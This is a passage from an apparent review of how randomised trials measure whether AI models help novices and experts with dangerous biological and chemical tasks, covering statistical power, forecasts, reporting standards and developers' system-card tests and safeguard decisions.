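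If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished. If none of the other 31 could have done the hands-on work, the number would have stayed at 12. The true figure is probably in between, but it can't be determined from these data. Only a segmented test, which gave everyone the right selection before the hands-on stage, could have separated the difficulty of choosing materials from the difficulty of the hands-on work.

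Using each person's last attempt can also misidentify where they first went wrong. Someone might have started with the right selection, failed because of a handling mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the selection and changed it. The recount would put that person among those who chose wrongly, although the first failure came from a lack of manual skill.

A wrong choice can also come from the participant rather than the model. The participant may have left out information the model needed, or ignored good advice, as users did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to compare each person's prompts, the model's replies and the notebook.

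The 41% comes from the AI arm alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. In the original coding, the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. If people in the control arm also requested several options and then used the wrong ones, their hands-on success rate was also higher than it seemed. Manual work was still a serious obstacle in the AI arm, where 17 of the 29 people with workable choices failed.

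### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, including the wrong selection. The older models also performed much worse with poor prompts. This could matter a great deal to novices, who often leave out important details.

On this basis, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find more uplift. The assembly task gives a rough idea of how much. Raising the number of successes from 12 to 25 would take the AI arm from 16% to about 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. An uplift of 14 percentage points would be substantial, but this estimate assumes that the new model fixes every wrong choice, that everyone else does as well at the bench as the 29 did, and that novices follow correct advice. The estimate could also be too low, because a better model might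 help people with the hands-on work or get more of them started.

A diagnosis of model error can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classified 44% as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings concerned capability failures, such as inventing references. The wrong selections in the assembly task are also capability failures. A better model doesn't make its user's hands steadier, so a finding that novices lack manual skill should last longer, at least until people can get good guidance while they work.

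### Timing each stage with a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) recorded where people got stuck in a harmless exercise that also involved equipment. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics specialists, tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use its AI model, Claude. Over one day, the organisers timed the teams on eight tasks, from driving the robot with the manufacturer's controller to programming it to fetch the ball on its own.

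The team with Claude completed seven tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither robot fetched the ball autonomously.

In the separate timings, Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where people had to sort through conflicting information online. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out the robot's position.

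The team with Claude was slower on the steering and positioning tasks, but completion times alone don't show why. It spent longer on its steering program but built a better one, which showed live video from the robot, while the other team had to steer by occasional still pictures. On the positioning task, the team with Claude had nearly solved the problem in about the same time as the other team, but its map was the wrong way round. Instead of fixing the map, the team tried a completely different approach, failed, and went back to correct the original.

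Parts of the day worked like a segmented test. The team without Claude struggled to get data from the robot's laser sensor, so one member kept working on it while the others used the camera and went on to the next phase. If the organisers had required teams to finish each step before starting the next, this team might have spent most of the day on the sensor, and the organisers would not have learned how it performed on later steps.

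The organisers also helped a group that was stuck, as the staff at Los Alamos had. A claim online had misled the team without Claude into ruling out the easiest way to connect to the robot, and after they had struggled for a long time, the organisers gave them a hint. Without it, the team would probably have taken longer and might have completed fewer tasks, so the hint made Claude's advantage look smaller.

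Other features of the day probably made the advantage look larger. All the participants used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said it felt strange. Anthropic accepts that the gap would probably be smaller among people less used to AI. The teams also worked in the same room, and the robot programmed with Claude's help nearly ran into the other team's table, which hurt that team's morale. With only one team on each side, any difference could also come from who was on each team.

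Anthropic had timed the tasks separately, so it could later see how an AI did on the same tasks by itself. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three runs with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four programming tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
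| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Before the first experiment, Anthropic tested whether the older model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the work alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot, the same step that delayed the team without Claude. Less than a year later, connecting was no longer an obstacle for the AI.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but not with enough control to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this with some practice, by watching the ball and correcting their next move. Ilie and colleagues add that a coworker with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, and they expect current models could do so with more time and better supporting software.

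## Sample size, forecasts and reporting standards

Project Fetch and the pilot at Los Alamos were too small to give a reliable estimate of uplift. To calculate how many participants they need, researchers first have to guess how well people will do with and without AI. The guesses for the eight-week laboratory trial were badly wrong.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of repairing the bicycle from 10% to 25%. A study with 100 people in each arm would have a power of about 88%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, so it would have about a 12% chance of missing the effect. With 25 people in each arm, the power would be only about 40%.

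Researchers usually aim for statistical power of 80% or 90%. In *Statistical primer*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) consider it unethical to test too many people, and also to test too few, because a study that is too small may add nothing to existing knowledge.

### Working out the sample size

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for comparing two groups. For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, it becomes:

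n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people needed in each arm, p₁ is the expected success rate in the control arm, and p₂ is the expected rate in the AI arm. The terms in square brackets reflect how much results vary by chance. The z values come from the bell curve, with z₁ equal to 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ equal to 1.282 for 90% power.

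The laboratory trial's researchers expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. The calculation is then:

- (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.57
- 0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596 = 0.393
- (0.404 − 0.188)² = 0.0467
- n = 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467 = about 72

The researchers planned for 75 people in each arm, the number given by a slightly different version of the formula in Hickey and colleagues' primer. They aimed to recruit 160 in case some dropped out, and recruited 153.

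The one-sided test required fewer people than a two-sided test, which would have needed about 89 in each arm. The expected effect matters much more because it is squared in the sample size formula. As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed.

### A floor effect

Only 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence. Researchers call this a floor effect, where a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, which leaves little to compare. A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. If 97% of people can repair a bicycle without help, even a perfect chatbot can raise the success rate by only three percentage points.

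If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the terms in square brackets would add up to 0.176 and the difference squared would be 0.00436, so n = 8.57 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 350 people in each arm. The trial would have needed about 700 people, more than four times as many as it had.

A trial can detect a large benefit from AI even when few people in the control arm succeed. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 17% takes about 61 people in each arm, compared with about 186 for a rise from 40% to 55%. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a procedure that almost nobody can finish without AI. Their advice therefore works well for finding a large effect, but badly if AI only doubles a very low success rate.

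The planning figures came from simulations based on pilot tests, and most of the error was in two of the three core tasks:

| Task | Control arm, expected | Control arm, actual | AI arm, expected | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The researchers write that the control arm did much better at cell culture than anticipated, but their planning figure for that arm was almost exactly right. Their forecast was least accurate for the assembly task, where they expected AI to help most but the models often gave wrong advice.

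*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate success rates, or more time for participants to finish. A pilot with ten people is little use for this, because if one succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

### No significant difference is not the same as no effect

Gan points out that when a test finds no significant difference, the statistics alone can't show whether there is no effect or the study missed one.

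After the trial, the researchers calculated that they had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with AI. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the success rate. Solving the sample-size formula for power gives slightly lower values, about 34% and 67%.

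Gan warns against calculating power after a study because the result usually adds nothing to the P value. That criticism applies to calculations that use the observed effect. The trial's researchers avoided this problem by choosing two hypothetical effects, but they still relied on the observed control rate. That rate was based on only five successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

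A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. The trial's interval for the difference between the arms allowed for a gain from AI of at most 6.9 percentage points. This rules out the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for, but not a doubling from 6.6%, which would be a gain of 6.6 points.

The trial rules out the expected gain in percentage points but not the expected risk ratio. The planning figures imply a risk ratio of about 2.1, which is below the interval's upper limit of 2.62. Both can be true because the control arm's success rate is also uncertain. If that rate was 3%, a risk ratio of 2.1 would add only about three percentage points.

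The researchers' pooled model of all five tasks also has an upper limit of 2.62, which they cite as evidence that average uplift is likely to be modest. "Modest" understates the top of that range, where a task that 10% of novices can do without AI could be done by 26% with AI.

Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The trial's interval rules out a gain of ten percentage points but not a gain of five, so the result of such a test would have depended on which threshold the researchers had chosen.

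### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts, and 17 were virologists. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts for the core sequence:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
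| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who know a procedure well forget how hard it is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The errors fit a wider pattern. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts for 100 research projects in *Forecasting Social Science* and found that people overestimate treatment effects on average. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Still, the average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

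The forecasts would have been useful for planning the sample size. With the median forecasts of 12% and 27%, the formula gives about 115 people in each arm, and with the superforecasters' figures it gives about 280. But the trial's researchers approached the institute only in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over.

Recording the forecasts still made the result more informative. Without them, people could easily have said afterwards that they never expected much from AI. METR also values the trial for showing how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

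Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and again estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a reasonably small change for a trial with so few successes.

The forecasters' new predictions for the AI arm look overconfident. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. But the 2025 result, four successes among 77 people, is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 13%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made the wrong selection in the assembly task, so forecasters who had initially overestimated AI may have underestimated it in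 their new predictions.

### The case for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that uplift studies shouldn't rely on formal hypothesis tests. They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also say that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, so learning how AI changes what people do is more useful.

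They want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes in each part of a procedure. They also want observations of how people use the AI to count as a main outcome, alongside any measurements. For example, the red-button problem led them to suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, an idea they would not have got from a success rate alone.

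Their argument about differences between participants is weak, because random assignment deals with this problem and a larger sample reduces the differences that remain by chance. Without some measure of chance, readers can't tell whether three successes against two reflect a real difference. Their argument about purpose is better, but developers sometimes have to make a decision, as Anthropic did when it chose safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

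As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest that the AI group should be about as large as one divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, which they think would be enough to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 will succeed. Even if one person did, that wouldn't show that the AI was responsible.

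### The case for medical-trial standards

Other researchers want uplift studies to follow the standards used in medical trials. One is preregistration, which means publicly recording the main outcome and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most interesting one. Another is CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain, including how researchers chose the sample size and assigned participants, and how many participants dropped out.

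The laboratory trial did both. Readers can check the sample-size calculation because the researchers published their planning figures. They can also see that the researchers, before they knew who was in which arm, replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to very few successes.

Many uplift studies report far less. One person interviewed for the working paper *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Some details of biological studies are too sensitive to publish. Interviewees suggested giving the public enough information to interpret the results and restricting the rest to approved readers.

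The most detailed proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Christopher Kelly and colleagues, which sets out 33 guidelines. They ask researchers to:

- choose one main outcome in advance and calculate the sample size
- report the size of effects with confidence intervals
- pilot the tasks and check for floor and ceiling effects
- write down how they expect AI to help and how it might fail to
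- record harms, such as loss of skill
- share data and code where possible

In their most demanding guideline, Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of P < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. They argue that the field is young, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and early false positives could set a bad precedent. If AI has no effect, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%.

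Testing at the 0.005 significance level requires many more participants. With a two-sided test at that level, the laboratory trial would have needed about 140 people in each arm, even if its planning figures had been right. When researchers have no earlier results, Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4, which requires about 210 to 370 people in each arm for 90% power. The median study discussed in the interviews had 110 people in total.

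A strict threshold may also be the wrong choice for research on misuse. A false positive in a drug trial could lead doctors to prescribe something useless, but when a trial tests whether AI helps people do something dangerous, a false negative may be worse, because a developer could take the result as reassurance. Gan notes that researchers sometimes use a more lenient threshold when missing a real effect is the greater concern. Kelly and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking researchers to treat P values as a matter of degree and say how strong the evidence is.

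They acknowledge that their guidelines are expensive to follow, especially for small teams, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

### How far the two approaches can be combined

The two sides disagree more about how to use the data than about which data to collect. Kelly and colleagues ask for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to help explain the results. Romero-Severson and colleagues want objective measurements at each stage, accept that larger studies are better, and suggest that several organisations could run them together. The laboratory trial had a preregistered main outcome and also collected participants' conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues later used these records to find the wrong choices in the assembly task.

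Reporting an estimate with a confidence interval would address part of Romero-Severson and colleagues' objection to yes-or-no tests. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended estimating effect sizes instead of relying only on tests of whether AI helps. Others favoured measuring parts of a task separately, which the segmented procedure from Los Alamos would make easier.

Some conflicts remain, such as whether staff should help people who get stuck. Researchers exploring a problem may want to change the procedure halfway through, but the procedure in a preregistered trial has to stay fixed. An explanation drawn from transcripts could fit those participants by chance, so researchers need to test it on new ones. The simplest solution is to do the descriptive work in a pilot and then run a larger trial with fixed rules.

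The larger trial is difficult to run. Hickey and colleagues note that researchers who can't recruit enough people may be able to combine their results with those of other small studies, provided they report everything openly and minimise bias. METR's proposal to run trials about twice a year would provide more results to combine. However, each trial would probably test different models, so the combined estimate would be more precise but wouldn't describe any single model.

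## From a trial result to a claim about capability or risk

Even a precise estimate of uplift describes only the people, task and models in the trial. Suppose again that 25 of 100 people repair a bicycle with a chatbot and 10 of 100 do so without it. Someone might conclude that the chatbot can guide a novice through a repair, which is a claim about capability. A prediction that bicycle shops will lose customers is more like a claim about risk, because it also depends on how many people have a broken bicycle, own the tools and want to do the job themselves. The trial measured none of those things.

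Laws now depend on such inferences. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. They warn that weak or poorly explained studies can create false confidence or lead to unnecessarily strict rules.

### From the result to the model's capability

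Luca Righetti, who worked on the eight-week laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that such trials may understate what a model can do outside the trial. Many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and other people may take months to build tools that make the model more useful.

Some features of the trial probably made success easier than it would be elsewhere, and others made it harder.

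| Feature of the eight-week trial | Novices' success with AI, compared with other settings |
|---|---|
| Four hours of training in using AI | Lower than for people with months of practice |
| Ordinary chatbots with no specialised tools | Lower than with such tools |
| Models from mid-2025 | Probably lower than with current models |
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Higher than for people who must find their own |
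| Separate, partly simplified tasks | Higher than for the whole workflow |
| Pay and a fixed timetable | Could be either |

Paid participants could do better or worse than novices would outside the trial. A wage keeps people coming back who would otherwise have given up, but an hourly wage doesn't reward participants for finishing. Someone with a strong reason of their own to succeed might work much harder.

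A feature of a trial can inflate the success rate without inflating uplift. Supplying the materials helped both arms, but it also removed some of the planning and buying that AI could have helped with. If AI is especially good at those tasks, the trial overstated success and understated uplift.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives reasons to discount impressive results. It finds that AI tends to perform worse in real use than on well-defined tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering. It also finds that getting the best scientific work from a model takes scientific expertise, experience with AI and often several attempts, and that performance drops quickly when the user steers the model badly.

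These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the discount should be. It used them to help explain why a model near one of its danger thresholds had not crossed it. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can check that judgement. The point about users may also stop being true, because people can get better at steering a model after its release.

A trial measures how well people can use a model for a task now. A developer deciding whether to release the model often needs to know how well people would do with it after several years of getting better at using AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse these two questions.

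### Results that age

METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but as an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, a trial needs new participants every time. Journal reviewers who ask how another model would have done may be asking for a new study.

Repeating the trial with the same kind of people wouldn't isolate the effect of the new model either. Another interviewee pointed out that people become more familiar with AI within six months, which changes how they perform. If uplift in the bicycle study rose from 15 to 25 points in a year, the chatbot, its users, or both might have improved.

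An old result is still partly useful. The success rate of people without AI should change more slowly than that of people with it, at least if researchers can keep AI out of the control arm. Righetti notes that knowing this rate will make later trials easier to interpret.

### From capability to risk

Misuse trials have to restrict what participants can attempt, because a trial can test only a few of the many ways to pursue a harmful goal. An interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Large uplift on one realistic pathway, however, is a reason for concern regardless of the results on the others.

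METR describes the laboratory trial as a direct test of only one threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how). Righetti still thinks the trial has lessons for other threat models, partly because models that score well on benchmarks in one field tend to score well in others. But that correlation concerns models working alone, and users can get stuck for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Even within the laboratory trial, the AI arm was 14 points ahead in cell culture and three points behind in assembly.

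Researchers also can't recruit would-be attackers for a trial, so they use students, professionals or experts in the field instead. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants differ systematically from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. Cost causes a milder version of the same problem. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

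Decisions about misuse often depend on what a few unusually able or determined people could do, whereas trials mostly measure averages. An AI arm of 77 randomly chosen people would have about a 7% chance of including anyone from the most able 0.1% of the population. If only such people could succeed with AI, the trial would probably record no successes. Recruiting students makes able participants more likely, but it doesn't make anyone as determined as a real attacker.

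A trial usually tests only part of what someone would have to do, so its result has to be combined with the chances of success at the other parts. Suppose restoring an abandoned bicycle includes replacing the gear cable, and AI raises success at that part from 10% to 25%. If success at each part is independent, the number of restored bicycles depends heavily on how often people complete the rest.

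| Success at all other parts | Restored without AI, per 10,000 attempts | Restored with AI, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,250 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 |
| 2% without AI, 5% with AI | 20 | 125 |

In the first two rows, AI multiplies the number of successes by 2.5, the risk ratio from the trial, but it adds 750 bicycles in one and 30 in the other. In the last row, AI also helps with the other parts, so the true ratio is 6.25, much higher than the trial's 2.5. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people would try and how much harm each success would do, which a trial doesn't measure.

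In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic accepts that this last inference is hard. It says that hands-on laboratory knowledge, practical constraints and the difficulty of obtaining materials affect the real risk but are difficult to quantify. It is supporting longer studies of some of these factors.

Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. Where a question changes too quickly for any study to settle it, they recommend adding forecasts and scenarios. One interviewee suggested that before a trial, experts should be asked how well its tasks represent the real concern, and the implications of each possible result should be recorded. That would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards as unrealistic.

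### Human trials in system cards

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

Anthropic's recent system cards include several tests with people, but most of the participants had PhDs or worked alongside someone who did:

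| Model | Test | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Writing a virology protocol | 12 biologists | 6 biologists |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Written exercise in chemistry | 7 chemists | 3 chemists |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease | 6 teams | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The same crop exercise | 5 teams | None |

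The virology trial contrasts sharply with the novice trials described earlier, because its participants were trained biologists. They had 16 hours to write a protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports these averages:

| Group | Participants or runs | Critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
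| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable, and the actual average was well above that. Anthropic adds that there would still be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

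People with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors on average than people with Opus 4.6. This could be chance, since each group had ten people, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Small differences in conditions can make it hard to compare models across trials, even when the same company runs them with the same scoring.

Companies also use different baselines. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's policy uses 2021. AI models were better in 2023 than in 2021, so the same new model could show less uplift by Anthropic's standard than by OpenAI's.

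The crop exercise had more influence on Anthropic's decisions than its size would suggest. Each team paired a biologist with someone experienced with AI, and some of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. With Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might be near the higher threshold, because AI seemed to have removed the specialists' advantage.

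That conclusion needs evidence that the specialists would have done better without AI, and no team in the trial worked without it. If all six teams had been equally good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but nobody measured this.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Together, the exercises suggest that any remaining specialist advantage on this task is fairly small, but they can't show how much of the similarity between the teams is due to AI.

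Experts who probe a model also rate how much it helps them. Anthropic decided in advance that a median rating of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 would be a meaningful sign that a model had reached the lower threshold. Mythos Preview got a median of 2. Several experts felt that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, and a third gave it a 0. These ratings depend heavily on who gives them, and they don't compare anyone's performance with and without AI.

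*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a newer team exercise from the models' card. In its two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the AI. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without AI, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The 72.5-day figure for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so it doesn't suggest that the newer model helps less.

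Mowshowitz agrees that the new model did not cross the higher threshold, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden change in advance. The first objection is hard to answer, because without a stated threshold, each small improvement can look acceptable next to the one before it.

OpenAI's newest biology tests mainly evaluate the model working alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent computational methods and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift in the simulated laboratory, and that test has no human user whose performance the model could improve.

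OpenAI also asked two leading experts to question GPT-6.2 Astra with short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They found it weak at coming up with new ideas for threats. This was a reasonable way to look for dangerous answers without recruiting novices, but an expert pretending to be a novice can still recognise a good answer, so the exercise doesn't show what a real novice would do with one.

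SecureBio's outside assessment of the same model, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), did not include a novice trial either. It covers knowledge questions, tasks the model performed alone, refusals and questioning by SecureBio's own virologists. The model scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts averaged 21.6%. SecureBio excluded questions that the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge, not how much help the public can get from it.

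### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Novice trials now influence Anthropic's decisions less than they did when one contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the lower threshold, so it assumed that the model did and applied the safeguards. MCNAIR's outside review of that decision notes that this is why the assessment focuses on whether the model can replace or speed up experts. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

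This is sensible if the safeguards are good and cause legitimate users little inconvenience. It also avoids treating an inconclusive trial as proof of safety, which is the worst way to use one. But it leaves open how much the models help novices, which other people still need to know. For example, a government deciding whether to require the same safeguards of every developer needs evidence that they address a real problem.

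Concern about the higher threshold has also led to safeguards before a model clearly crossed it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold but still restricted access to some of its biological abilities. The newest models follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

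### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, so it had too little time to run an eight-week trial.

Righetti's proposal for METR is to schedule trials independently of model releases. Developers would keep testing every model with benchmarks, while separate teams would run thorough trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later. Each trial would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do with AI. If constant evidence became necessary, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

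Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle to large trials than the shortage of people who can run them well. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A benchmark can be reused on later models, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which the benchmark can no longer rule out danger.

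He also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use all the models, as in the laboratory trial. Estimating the uplift from each model separately would require an arm for each, so the trial would need more participants or its estimates would be less precise.

Trials the size of the last one could detect a large change. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI and 21.6% with it, a trial with 77 people in each arm would have about an 86% chance of finding a significant difference with a one-sided test. It would probably miss a rise to 13%. Two such trials a year could therefore show that benchmarks had begun to correspond to large uplift, but they couldn't measure precisely how much uplift corresponds to a given benchmark score.

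The proposal depends on releases being meaningfully reversible. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. Righetti considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the argument fails when a developer can't withdraw a release, when the possible harm before the next trial is too great, or when that trial is too far away. Models that anyone can download are the clearest case of this failure, so developers would need evidence before releasing them.

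Tightening safeguards also takes preparation. Righetti estimates that teams of engineers spent months developing recent filters for dangerous requests, and argues that companies should have such filters ready before a trial shows they are needed. Otherwise, a release could be reversible in principle, but the company could still need months to develop the safeguards.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested staggered product releases as a cheaper source of evidence. Companies often release a product to some users before others, and researchers can compare the two groups if the order is unrelated to users' skill or motivation. This could work well for office tasks or programming. It is much less useful for misuse, because nobody can ask users to attempt the harmful task and measure the results.

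### Novices or experts

Some critics think novice trials study the wrong people. They argue that someone with partial training will benefit from a better model before a complete beginner does, because that person knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial detects novice uplift, more experienced people may have been getting dangerous help for years, in which case a developer that waited for novices to succeed would act too late.

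Two past attacks give this argument some support. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. But both cases predate modern AI, so they only show who could attempt such attacks when expertise was scarce. The worry about novices is that AI could make that expertise easier to get.

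Anthropic's tests fit the claim that expertise helps people use AI. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more useful scientific help to people with more expertise, though chemists working outside their specialty also did better with it than with the internet alone. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Neither finding comes from a trial comparing uplift for novices and experts, so they support the claim but don't settle it.

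The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause mass harm, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biologists with PhDs. That gives about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts. If both groups were equally likely to try, an expert would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk.

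This calculation assumes that the wish to cause harm is equally common in both groups, but nobody knows whether it is. The result also depends on novices' chance of success. If that chance is practically zero, having 300 of them adds almost no risk, but if AI raises it to even one in a thousand, novices could easily become the larger problem. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep measuring novices' success, though it doesn't justify ignoring experts.

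Another reply is that some experts can already do what a novice can't, so AI may add less to their ability. That is plausible for known procedures but less convincing for new research, where an expert may lack one skill that AI could supply, or may use AI to save months of work.

Expert trials are also harder to run. METR points out that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that such research needs stricter oversight. Experts also vary much more than novices do, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience may both qualify.

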